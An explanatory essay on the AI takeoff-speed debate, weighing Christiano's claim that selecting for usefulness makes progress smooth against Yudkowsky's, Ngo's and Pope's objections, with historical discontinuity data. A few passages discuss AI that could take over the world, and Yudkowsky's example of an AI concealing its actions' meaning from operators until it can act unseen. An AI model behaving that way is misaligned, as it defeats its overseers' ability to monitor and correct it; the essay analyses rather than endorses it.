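# Will AI improve steadily and evenly when developers optimise it for usefulness?

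## The claim and the terms it uses

In *Takeoff speeds*, a blog essay posted on 24 February 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that people who build AI will aim for usefulness, and that "progress in usefulness is much more likely to be linear" for that reason. Usefulness here means how much valuable work a system can do for its users, rather than its score on a test.

The claim comes from a long dispute over whether powerful AI will arrive suddenly or gradually. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Scott Alexander, 2022) recounts a 2008 blog debate on the question between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected a change spread over decades, like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in anything from a few hours to a few years. Paul Christiano later argued for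 gradual progress, though he gave a sudden leap about a one in three chance. The question matters mostly because it affects how much warning people will have. Gradual progress would let them test weaker systems and see how they misbehave before stronger ones exist, whereas a sudden leap would require precautions to be ready beforehand. One precedent for a leap is the evolution of humans from chimpanzee-like apes in a short time, and Christiano made the claim about usefulness in reply to it.

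### Three claims in one word

Readers may take "linear" to mean that progress will have no jumps, that its rate will be roughly constant, or that skills will advance evenly, so that a system good at one kind of work is about as good at the others. Each of these can be true while the other two are false.

Progress is *continuous* if it has no jumps, meaning that slightly smaller advances lead up to every large one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have brought the same improvement. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies how AI may develop; AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most of what people can.) For example, computer chess performance rose in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of ordinary progress at once. AI Impacts excludes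 measures that start from zero, because the first scooter of a new make would otherwise count as infinitely many years of progress. This rule is harder to apply to AI, because when a model has a skill that its predecessor lacked altogether, someone has to decide whether that is a jump or the start of a new measure.

Continuous progress can still be very fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* (2020) uses Christiano's definition, in which very powerful AI comes before incredibly powerful AI, early enough for the economy to grow by, say, 50 per cent before it grows by 100 per cent. Christiano guessed that years would separate the two, but the definition allows a much shorter gap.

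*Linear* progress is progress at a constant rate on a stated scale. The scale must be stated because the same record can be a straight line on one scale and a steepening curve on another. A *well-rounded* system has strengths and weaknesses spread across skills much as people's are. The opposite is *jaggedness*, where a system is far better than people at some tasks but worse at others that people find no harder.

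Three invented office assistants show how the claims come apart. Measure each by the hours of work it saves a small firm every week.

The first assistant only translates letters. It saves one hour a week at first and becomes 3 per cent more useful every month, so after ten years it saves about 35 hours a week. There are no sudden jumps, but the yearly gain is far from constant. The weekly saving grows by less than half an hour in the first year and by more than ten hours in the tenth. The assistant still cannot do other tasks, such as adding up an invoice.

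Suppose the firm instead buys a different translation program, whose maker releases a new version every five years, each saving ten hours more than the last. On a graph covering thirty years, the versions lie on a straight line. But the program doesn't improve between releases, and each release brings five years' worth of improvement at once. The rate is constant only as an average over decades, because a rate that was constant from day to day would allow no jumps.

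The last assistant does everything a clerk does. For eight years it does every task equally badly and saves two hours a week. Then one update makes it as good as an experienced clerk at every task, and it saves forty hours a week. After that it stops improving. Its skills were even throughout, though they improved in one huge jump rather than at a constant rate.

The claims are separate, but one can bear on another. AI Impacts considers an argument that unevenness produces jumps. If a system can replace a person only once it is adequate at every part of a job, it will by then be far better than a person at some parts. For instance, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for general use, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, and cycling would suddenly become safer. AI Impacts replies that machines seldom have to replace a person in one go, because they can usually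 work alongside people first. The AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly argues in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), a critique of Christiano's argument, that people can fill in what an AI lacks. An AI can therefore be valuable without being good at every aspect of a job, whereas an animal has to be well-rounded to survive. If that is right, usefulness can increase smoothly while skills remain uneven.

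### What Christiano argued for

Christiano argued at length that there would be no jumps. It is less clear that he argued for a constant rate. In the passage that Ngo quotes, the sentences before "linear" contrast continuous change with extremely rapid change, so the word may mean little more than "without jumps". For economic output, he forecast "continuously accelerating hyperbolic growth" in the same essay rather than a straight line, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year.

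A written conversation from three years later, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), helps a little. In it, Christiano described a model as getting more useful fairly smoothly "with each doubling (or year of AI research)". So the constant rate, if Christiano meant one, is probably something like equal gains for each doubling in scale, rather than a fixed number of extra dollars a year.

The claim that AI will improve evenly is a further inference, which Christiano does not make. The word "well-rounded" comes from Alexander's paraphrase of the argument. Alexander reasons that companies care about every skill that would improve their product, so if a trivial change would make it ten times better they will make that change, and no skill will be neglected until somebody thinks to enable it. That more or less follows from selection for usefulness, but a skill can get plenty of attention and still be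 weak. A company that wants the most useful product will spend its next million dollars wherever the money adds the most usefulness, until every skill offers the same return on further spending, and at that point some skills can still be much weaker than others. If arithmetic is cheap to improve and tact is expensive, the best product that money can buy will be brilliant at arithmetic and mediocre at tact. Concluding that systems will be well-rounded requires a further assumption, for example that skills improve together.

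### How developers make a current model

Most of today's general-purpose AI is built around a language model, which is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and produces text. Over 100 independent experts wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report describes the stages by which developers make a language model.

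The first stage of training is *pretraining*. Given the start of a passage, the model predicts what comes next. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better. Training repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful and may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer.

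The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model produces outputs, good ones receive a reward and bad ones a penalty, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. Developers have two main sources for the reward.

One source is human preference. People compare answers and choose the one they prefer, and training pushes the model towards answers like the ones they chose. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's InstructGPT used this method to make models follow instructions. ChatGPT brought the method to the general public in November 2022.

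The other source is an automatic check. The model attempts a problem in mathematics or programming, and software checks whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests. Nobody has to judge the result, so developers can run the process on huge numbers of problems. They use this kind of training to produce *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. The first of these appeared in 2024. Much valuable work can't be checked automatically. One way to train models on such work is to have an expert write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and reward the model for meeting it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) belongs to this line of work.

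A finished model can answer questions. Developers turn it into an *agent* by connecting it to tools and adding software that lets it search the web, run programs, keep notes and check the result of each step before choosing the next. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI defines an agent as a system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools it has. For example, a chatbot asked about a fault in a program gives advice, while an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

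Throughout this process, developers use *benchmarks* to measure how good the model is. A benchmark is a standardised test, with a set of tasks and a rule for marking them, so that anyone can compare one model's score with another's. Developers typically alternate between reinforcement learning and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

### Where usefulness comes in

Very little of this training aims at usefulness directly. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, and developers account for usefulness only when they choose what text to include. Training on human preferences comes closer, but raters reward answers that look good, which may not be the ones that would save the most work. Training on checkable tasks rewards correct results. In each case, the algorithm that adjusts the weights optimises a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for usefulness.

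Companies select for usefulness when they decide which models to release, which skills to train next and which projects to drop. Customers do so when they decide what to pay for. The tests behind those decisions have become more like paid work. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that by the middle of 2026, the main focus of flagship model evaluation had shifted from question answering to long tasks, agents' tasks and tasks weighted by economic value.

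Christiano saw part of this in 2018. In the quoted passage, he concedes that a skill can quite often go from not mattering to mattering within a single training process, and denies only that this happens to the research community as a whole. So the claim is about the field, in which many people notice what their systems cannot do and work to fix it. It requires people to keep correcting training targets that match usefulness poorly, but it does not require any one target to match it well.

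### Three positions and where they part

Christiano holds that usefulness will grow steadily because developers select for it. Yudkowsky holds that capability can jump whatever developers are aiming for, because a small change in design may produce many abilities at once. The third position is that developers can train only on what they can measure, so their systems will be strong where measurement is easy and weak elsewhere.

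That last view comes from Ngo's worry about "capabilities misspecification", which is that developers may know what abilities they want and still fail to specify them to the training algorithm. The view doesn't fully match either side of the older dispute. Someone who holds it can agree with Christiano that there will be no jumps, and expect a system to improve smoothly but unevenly across abilities. Ngo concluded instead that if training targets don't capture what developers want, the developers' good intentions do little to prevent jumps.

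The disagreements come down to a handful of questions:

- Are there simple changes that would make an AI system far more useful, and will developers find them promptly or overlook some of them for years? (Ngo's very rough estimate was a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue all such changes.)
- On which scale, if any, is progress a straight line?
- When developers train a model on tasks with automatic checks, how much do its other skills improve?
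- Do the weakest skills catch up, and how far do they limit the value of the strong ones in the meantime?
- Does a system with a higher test score do more valuable work?
- Once AI systems do a large part of AI research, does progress speed up gradually, or does it break away?

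## Why selecting for usefulness might make progress steady

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes the difference between humans and chimpanzees as the evidence people usually give for expecting AI to leap ahead. The two species share an ancestor that lived a few million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but seems to work in much the same way, yet only humans have built cities and nuclear reactors. If a modest change to a brain could add so much ability, a modest change to an AI design might do the same. Developers can also triple the computing power behind a system much faster than evolution can triple the size of a brain.

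The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is especially awkward for Christiano's general argument for gradual progress. He argues that somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse AI will already transform the world. Chimpanzees look a lot like slightly worse humans, but they haven't transformed the world.

Christiano replies that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution never selected them for usefulness. Ngo, who quotes the reply at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, calls it the *changing selection pressures argument*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

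1. Evolution selected for the reproductive success of individuals. It did not select for technology, science or the accumulation of culture.
2. A quantity changes smoothly while selection acts on it directly, but other quantities can change very fast.
3. People who build AI select for usefulness.
4. So the usefulness of AI will probably rise smoothly.

### Why the premises might be true

Christiano gives several reasons for the first premise. The abilities that later gave humans such an advantage have little to do with a chimpanzee's daily problems. Natural selection can't favour a skill for benefits that will come many generations later. It also acts mostly on individuals, whereas culture mostly benefits groups, and an ape that teaches its neighbour a better way to crack nuts gains little. Ngo adds that language is useless without both a speaker and a listener, and that the speaker may be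 lying. He is not sure this explains why other animals lack culture, because altruism faced similar obstacles and evolved anyway, perhaps by starting among relatives. He gave it a 45 per cent chance of being the main explanation.

The selection pressures also changed over time. As a species and its surroundings change, a skill that used to be worthless can become useful, and evolution then begins to favour it quite suddenly. Christiano doesn't expect this kind of shift in AI research as a whole.

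Christiano says less about why the second premise should hold, but the reasoning seems to be that if a simple change would greatly improve something many people are trying to improve, one of them has probably made it already, leaving only changes that are small or difficult. Where nobody is trying, a simple and powerful change can go unmade for a very long time and then arrive as a side effect of something else. Chimpanzees may have been a few such changes away from culture for millions of years.

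Selecting for usefulness can prevent a sudden late jump without preventing large gains, as a hypothetical machine shows. Its skill grows by one point a year, and its usefulness equals its skill, or ten times its skill if it can learn from written instructions. Designers who want usefulness add this ability in the first year, so usefulness rises in equal steps from 10 to 100 by the tenth year. Designers who care only about skill don't think to add it, and the machine acquires it by accident in the tenth year. Its usefulness rises from 1 to 9 over the first nine years, then jumps to 100. Both machines get the same tenfold gain, but the first gets it when its skill is low, so the gain adds 9 points of usefulness instead of 90.

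So the argument allows for big proportional gains, provided they come early. Christiano makes much the same point in conversation with Yudkowsky. He says a jump depends on whether people build the first version of something before or after it would be a very big deal. He thinks they usually build it somewhat before, and then improve it.

One reason to expect valuable abilities early is that designers can give up other things to get them. Christiano argues that if the ability to learn anything is so valuable, designers will accept a slow or expensive system in order to have it, and the first general systems will be poor in other respects. He therefore rejects the picture of a weak AI as a person with a gradually shrinking handicap, able to learn anything only once the handicap is gone. Yudkowsky finds Christiano's argument "very plausibly true" but denies that it implies a gradual effect on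 the world.

Christiano has also suggested in an interview that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, might conceivably beat humans at both. If that is right, the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee should be more useful than a chimpanzee, because although it would be much less capable than a human, all its capability would be directed at paid work.

The other reason is that developers could profit from less powerful AI first. Christiano argues that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to spend half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and collect six months of huge profits. A government could likewise have bought a large military advantage earlier and for less.

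Heavy spending should also make progress smoother, because it is easier to improve things on which people have spent little. Christiano gives the example of the board game Go. Computer Go improved abruptly when a large team at the AI company DeepMind took over a problem that had occupied lone programmers, and he guesses that progress would look much smoother plotted against spending than against time. He thinks the builders of very powerful AI won't find a field so neglected, because they will be competing with an industry that has already invested trillions of dollars.

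### How much the human case should count

Even if this explanation is only plausible, it weakens the evidence from human evolution. Christiano considers the difference between what evolution selects for and what engineers select for "a much more parsimonious explanation" of why humans leapt ahead when most technologies don't than the idea that intelligence is unlike other technologies. He adds that the more probable his explanation was to begin with, the less anyone should learn about intelligence from the human leap.

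The limit comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at human history, that selection works as Christiano describes. Assume that it would then almost certainly produce a leap, even if intelligence is quite an ordinary technology. The probability of a leap, given that intelligence is ordinary, is therefore at least about *p*. Given that intelligence is special, the probability of a leap can't be more than 1. Hence

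odds that intelligence is special, after seeing the leap ≤ odds before ÷ *p*

Someone might start with a 10 per cent chance that intelligence is special, which is odds of one to nine, and give Christiano's story an even chance. The leap can then at most double those odds to two to nine, or about 18 per cent. If they give the story only a one in ten chance, the leap can raise the probability that intelligence is special to at most about 53 per cent. The result therefore depends a good deal on how believable the story was in advance, and Yudkowsky thinks that theories built to explain away a few contrary facts often aren't very believable.

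### The test by doublings of world output

Christiano predicts that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He will be wrong if the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

If output doubled in sixteen years, then in eight, four, two and one, growth would speed up enormously, but the prediction would hold because the four-year doubling would be over before the one-year doubling began. It would fail if growth stayed at 3 per cent until AI doubled output in a single year.

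Christiano originally chose these numbers because he believed a failure would break any plausible historical precedent. He later withdrew that claim. One set of estimates for the distant past includes two occasions, around the start of farming, when output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. He is somewhat sceptical of these estimates and expects revisions to soften them.

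The test measures something that matters to nearly everyone, AI's effect on the economy. But that effect can lag far behind what AI can do, and Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to hold output near its old trend until very late. The test also gives little early warning, because AI will already have changed the world a great deal by the time anyone can confirm a four-year doubling.

### What evolution was selecting for

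Ngo reads the first premise partly as a complaint that evolution is stupid, and asks whether AI researchers might overlook simple improvements for just as long. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the argument is about what is being selected for, and that the cleverness of the selector hardly matters. Evolution wasn't selecting for culture at all, so it can't be said to have failed to produce it. Shah would still expect continuous progress if developers were as clumsy as evolution but kept judging their systems by usefulness. He suspects that cleverness can even make jumps more likely, since deep understanding led to nuclear weapons.

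Shah imagines himself as a physicist who picks up a fair amount of mathematics over years of studying physics. He then decides to work on general relativity, needs abstract algebra for it, and learns the subject much faster than a typical beginner. On a graph, his ability in algebra would be flat for years and then shoot up, while his ability in physics would show nothing odd. It would be strange to say that he had overlooked algebra or taken a weird path towards it, because he was trying to learn physics.

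This example explains well how an ability can improve suddenly when nobody is aiming at it, but it doesn't show that an ability somebody is aiming at will improve smoothly. It doesn't rule out, for instance, that a physics student could be stuck for a year and then suddenly understand. The half of the premise about targeted abilities still needs the earlier reasoning about simple improvements.

Ngo and Shah disagree about a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah says the monkeys would get there much more gradually than humans did, at least if the breeder can reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leans slightly the other way, because he suspects that culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human.

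### Pope's bottleneck

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, agrees that the human leap is poor evidence about AI, but for a different reason. He thinks nearly everything animals learned was lost as they evolved.

An animal learns throughout its life, and when it dies almost all of that learning is lost. The next generation inherits only a slight change in which genes are common. Pope roughly estimates that if a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts twenty years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments for every step that evolution takes. Humans reduce this loss by teaching their children. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns is passed on, culture still moves about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

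On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, and the leap came when culture removed a bottleneck in passing knowledge on. Pope argues that AI training has no such bottleneck, so no small change could suddenly make a billion times more learning available. Copying evolution would mean training millions of small models from scratch, deleting them all, and keeping only a slight adjustment to the design. Developers instead put most of their computing power into one large model, which keeps what it learns. They do start again with each new model, but each one uses several times as much computing power as the last, so keeping the old training would not save very much.

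Pope's argument doesn't depend on what evolution was selecting for, so it could hold even if Christiano's first premise is false. It applies best to what a model learns in training. If an AI agent also learns during a job but loses what it learned when the job ends, a way to keep that learning might remove a bottleneck similar to the one in animals, though on a smaller scale. Pope still thinks fast progress is possible in other ways, such as through AI systems doing AI research.

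### What happened with other technologies

Christiano's second premise is a claim about technology in general, so researchers can test it against history. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

AI Impacts measured a jump by counting the years of progress it represented at the earlier rate and subtracting the years that had actually passed. For example, if a figure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, a new invention that takes it to 800 brings 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". It called a jump "robust" if, in its judgement, the jump was a clear break with the earlier trend.

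*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 20 of the 38 trends it examined had at least one jump equal to more than ten years' progress. Twelve trends, or 32 per cent, had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events caused all of these jumps. The events include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons, which advanced the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years' progress. On average, large, robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in a trend. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the figures for technology in general are probably lower.

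The kind of trend matters more to Christiano's argument than the total. AI Impacts separated *features* from *performance proxies*. Features, such as the size of a ship, are good to have but aren't the main point of the effort. Performance proxies, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day, come close to the main point.

| Kind of trend | Trends | Jumps of more than ten years | Jumps per trend |
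|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 73 | 4.6 |
| Technical features, such as the brightness of lamps | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 |

The second premise predicts this, and some individual cases fit it well. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Its size was some 400 years ahead of the trend, assuming steady or exponential growth. It failed as a business, running at a loss for years and apparently never filling its holds. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. Grace suggests that such a gun had been possible for some time and that nobody had thought it worth building. Even nuclear weapons, despite their high energy per kilogram, were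 not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up.

The first non-stop Atlantic flight fits this pattern less well. People wanted to cross the ocean faster, yet the record speed roughly quadrupled in 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but those gains didn't affect the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The record then reflected all of them at once. A threshold like this can cause a jump even in the thing people are trying to improve.

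The performance row also has only six trends, so adding one jumpy trend could change its average a lot. Features may be easier to measure too, which would make their jumps easier to find. Grace lists as an open question whether trends jump less when people put more effort directly into them. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence for Christiano's view.

The survey gives less support for expecting a constant rate of progress, since about 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate. In 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material can carry electricity without resistance was rising by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year after it.

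Two of the trends concerned AI, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, and neither had a jump of more than ten years' progress. In a separate review of arguments about advanced AI, AI Impacts found no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely there than in other technologies, though it considers the question open.

### Abilities nobody is selecting for

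The second premise of Christiano's argument for steady progress covers both the features of a technology that people are optimising and those that nobody is. People who cite the argument tend to quote only the first half. The other features "change rapidly all the time", he writes in the passage that Ngo quotes. If the argument is right, AI should improve smoothly at what developers and customers care about, and fast and irregularly at other things.

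Suppose a company sells an assistant for bookkeeping. Its customers care about correct accounts, so the accounts get steadily better. Nobody at the company checks whether the assistant can imitate a particular person's writing. One year the developers add a lot of new text to the training data to help the assistant read odd invoices, and its imitations go from hopeless to convincing from one version to the next. This jump doesn't show up in any sales figure. If Christiano's argument is right, the jump shouldn't surprise us, and if anything we should expect it.

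Developers probably don't select for some harmful abilities, such as deceiving a system's own operators, because few customers pay for them. Steady growth in usefulness would give people little warning about those abilities. Testing for them would help people notice a jump, but it wouldn't make the abilities grow smoothly unless developers also started selecting for them.

When developers do start working on a neglected ability, the first gains may be abrupt. Christiano expects faster gains where people have spent little, and an ability that everyone has ignored will often have easy improvements left to make. A skill that suddenly becomes worth money could therefore improve very quickly at first, then steadily once developers have used up the easy changes.

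## Why progress might jump even when usefulness is the target

Yudkowsky accepts part of Christiano's explanation of the human leap. In their 2021 conversation, he agrees that evolution wasn't trying to make apes useful, and that general ability should grow somewhat differently when people aim for it. But he still thinks we can learn something about AI from the human case.

Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they aren't general. Building a nuclear power plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that apes never had to deal with, so evolution could not have trained an animal in each field separately. Humans manage all of it with brains that evolution selected for chipping stone axes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. Natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes, so if humans gained that many domains at once, a fairly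 small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have been enough. Yudkowsky concludes that somewhere among the possible designs "you move a bump and get a lump of capability".

This is a claim about which minds are possible, so if such a change exists, it exists whether evolution finds it by chance or a company searches for it. Rob Bensinger, who joined a later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, described the possibility as an algorithm unlike today's that could reason about science as well as people do, without enormous computing power. He saw whether such an algorithm is within reach as a fact about the physical world, and was confused about why the small impact of most past innovations should bear on it.

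Even if developers find such a change while their systems are still weak, as Christiano expects, Yudkowsky thinks this would gain them little time. Once they have a weak general system, they can give it a hundred times as much computing power, and nothing guarantees that the next steps will take years. The system may also start out with skills that no early human had, such as writing code or doing exact arithmetic.

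### A new design or a bigger brain

Yudkowsky's argument is much weaker if humans are just scaled-up chimpanzees. That would suggest that scaling up AI brings more of the same returns, which he agrees would make intelligence less dangerous by default.

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts when powerful AI will arrive, pressed Christiano on this a week later in a conversation with him and Yudkowsky. Christiano guessed that the difference between chimpanzees and humans is mostly brain size, or the number of neurons. Brains had been growing faster and faster among primates and birds long before humans appeared. Chimpanzees are also exceptionally clever animals, so he thinks they probably have most of what makes humans special.

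Yudkowsky replied that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, and that large dinosaurs could have afforded extra brain tissue more easily than any ape. If size were enough, one of them should have got there first. He concluded that our ancestors had better algorithms, which made each additional neuron worth more. (Christiano and Cotra answered that elephants have few synapses, the connections between neurons, relative to humans.)

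Cotra then pointed out that this supports a change in design somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not necessarily between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky granted that his model doesn't require the later change in the same way, though he still expects that a lot of brain circuitry changed in that period.

This seems like a significant concession, because the argument that the crucial change was small rested on the short time since humans and chimpanzees split. If most of the design work came earlier, the human leap looks more like a good design growing larger and then acquiring culture. A developer training ever larger models would at least pass through the sizes in between. Evolution passed through them too, and Yudkowsky points out that *Homo erectus* was a slightly worse human.

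### Most of the technology, little of the impact

Yudkowsky also objects to a step in Christiano's general argument. He agrees that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly powerful one, but disagrees that its effect will be nearly as large. He argues that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the impact. He asks which cryptocurrency used 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth as many transactions, and which non-human primate can drive a car with only ten times a human's accident rate.

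Bitcoin is a better counterexample to Christiano than the primate, because people were already trying to make digital money, whereas nobody has been breeding primates to drive. But money is useful only when other people accept it, so a currency that is nearly as good as the leading one can end up with almost no users. By contrast, an AI assistant that does a firm's bookkeeping nearly as well as the best one is still useful.

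Thresholds are a more general reason why a small improvement can have a large effect. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators will do nothing suspicious if it doesn't want to be caught. Once it can hide everything, it can act, so a small gain in its ability to conceal things completely changes its behaviour. He makes a similar point about a nuclear chain reaction.

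Christiano replied that he expects earlier systems that "could do practically the same thing", only more slowly or less well. On this view, if a model can design a computer chip in a day, there should have been a model some years earlier that could do it in a month, whether or not the two share many ideas. He has no strong view about whether there will be precursors that contain 90 per cent of the technology.

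Christiano also agrees that a single idea can take a project from failure to success. Yudkowsky gave the example of a system that works only after its builders learn about batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano expects this to happen to individual projects all the time but not to the best system in the field, because its builders have already made the easy improvements. A newcomer with a faster-improving method could still overtake them, though he bets that such a method will usually start slightly worse than the old one.

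### Whether smoothness is only an assumption

Yudkowsky's broadest complaint about *Takeoff speeds* is that it treats smooth progress as the default. He thinks Christiano shows that each argument for a sudden leap could be wrong, then returns to the default without arguing for it. Someone could write the opposite essay, treating a sudden leap as the default and listing gaps in the arguments for gradual progress. He calls Christiano's treatment of human evolution an argument from ignorance, because it amounts to saying that things were different then, so AI progress might be smooth now.

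Christiano answered that he based his expectation on history. He said that nobody had handpicked the examples of continuous change, and he asked for any technology other than nuclear weapons that had the kind of sudden impact Yudkowsky described. Yudkowsky suggested the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Christiano replied that the aeroplane had to improve a lot before it mattered, and that aviation had become an industry by then. AI Impacts found large jumps, so the record isn't quite as smooth as he makes it sound, but those jumps were a small part of all progress.

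The two also disagreed about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Yudkowsky argued that it contained little that was new and still broke the trend. Christiano tried to work out by how much, using Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind put its later version about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken sixteen years. It took about five, which put the program about eleven years ahead of the trend. Some of the gain came from using more hardware, and Christiano thought DeepMind's method of rating the program exaggerated its lead. His estimate of the jump began at five or six years and ended at about ten, which he admitted was "just a lot bigger than 5".

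DeepMind made ten years' progress in Go at once, which is a jump by almost anyone's standard, and Go skill was what it was trying to improve. So progress can jump even in an ability that developers target directly. Christiano attributes this jump to the earlier neglect of Go, so his view that progress will be steady depends on powerful AI coming from a field that many people already work in.

Yudkowsky doubts that AI will improve steadily and evenly, even if developers optimise it for usefulness. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, much of the world was spending money on transport, but hardly any of it went into similar machines. Likewise, the world could spend a trillion dollars on AI research while a small team outside the mainstream works on the design that matters. He compares Christiano's picture to a world without secrets, where everyone already knows which path will be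 profitable and many firms are investing in it.

This makes Christiano's view harder to test, because after any jump somebody can say that part of the field was uncrowded. He tried to make the view more definite. In the follow-up conversation he described current AI as a stereotypical industry, in which new ideas increasingly help no more than a modest increase in model size would. He also told Yudkowsky that he is surprised when research produces something worth much more than was spent on it.

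### Ngo's two questions

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo reduces the dispute to two questions. Would simple changes have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture? And will people continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems? He puts the probability of a yes at 50 per cent for the first and 30 per cent for the second, and says the questions are very hard to make precise.

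He calls a change simple, roughly, if 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for culture could have produced it. If such changes were available, selection for culture would probably have led apes to acquire it fairly gradually. If they weren't, culture must have been nearly useless to apes, or beyond their ability, until their other abilities were almost human, and selecting for it from the start wouldn't have helped much.

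Ngo gave a 40 per cent chance that the main obstacle was uselessness and a 15 per cent chance that it was complexity, since a skill such as an infant's ability to pick up language may need a lot of other machinery first. Complexity could hold developers up too. They might work on a skill for years without progress, then improve it quickly once their systems have the other skills it depends on.

He illustrates the first possibility with copying. Suppose each animal that learns a skill passes it on correctly with probability *p*. The first animal in the chain certainly has the skill, the second has it with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on. The expected length of the chain is therefore

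1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*)

If animals copy a skill successfully 90 per cent of the time, it lasts for 10 animals on average, and at 95 per cent it lasts for 20. The same five-point improvement matters little when animals copy badly, since going from 50 to 55 per cent lengthens the chain only from 2 to about 2.2. So as animals slowly get better at copying, culture is worth very little for a long time and then quickly becomes valuable. This is a steepening curve rather than a jump, but it could look like a jump if copying improved quickly near the end.

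One objection is that some skills are easier to copy than others. An animal may learn to catch fish by watching its mother long before it could learn to build a house that way. So even if each skill goes abruptly from dying out to lasting for generations, different skills will do so at different times, and the number a group can keep may grow smoothly. Ngo accepts that his example isn't conclusive, but adds that accurate copying probably matters more when skills build on one another, as they do in human culture, where a group that keeps forgetting how to make rope won't get as far as making nets.

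On the second question, Ngo points out that the field dismissed neural networks, the technology behind nearly all current AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen animals learn from each other would have predicted how much such learning could do for chimpanzees. Today's developers don't understand what training does inside their models well enough to know which big idea is missing. Even if they know what they want, they may train on the wrong target.

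If the questions are independent, Ngo's figures imply only a 15 per cent chance that both answers favour Christiano. Yet Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast change. He thought that after so many layers of argument and reply, it was no longer clear that they were arguing about the right thing. Finding an overlooked idea also need not cause a jump, because an idea that everyone misses for ten years may be worth only a few months' progress.

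### Finding an idea late

In AI, unlike in most fields, the available computing power grows a lot while an idea is overlooked. Ngo argues that this growth can make the eventual jump in progress either bigger or smaller.

Suppose a system gains one point of ability each time its developer uses ten times as much computing power, so that 1,000 units give it 3 points and a million give it 6. Then somebody has an idea that doubles the gain to two points per tenfold increase. If the developer is using 1,000 units when the idea arrives, the system goes from 3 points to 6. If the developer is already using a million, it goes from 6 to 12, a jump twice as large. Economists would call the idea and the computing power *complements*, because each makes the other more valuable.

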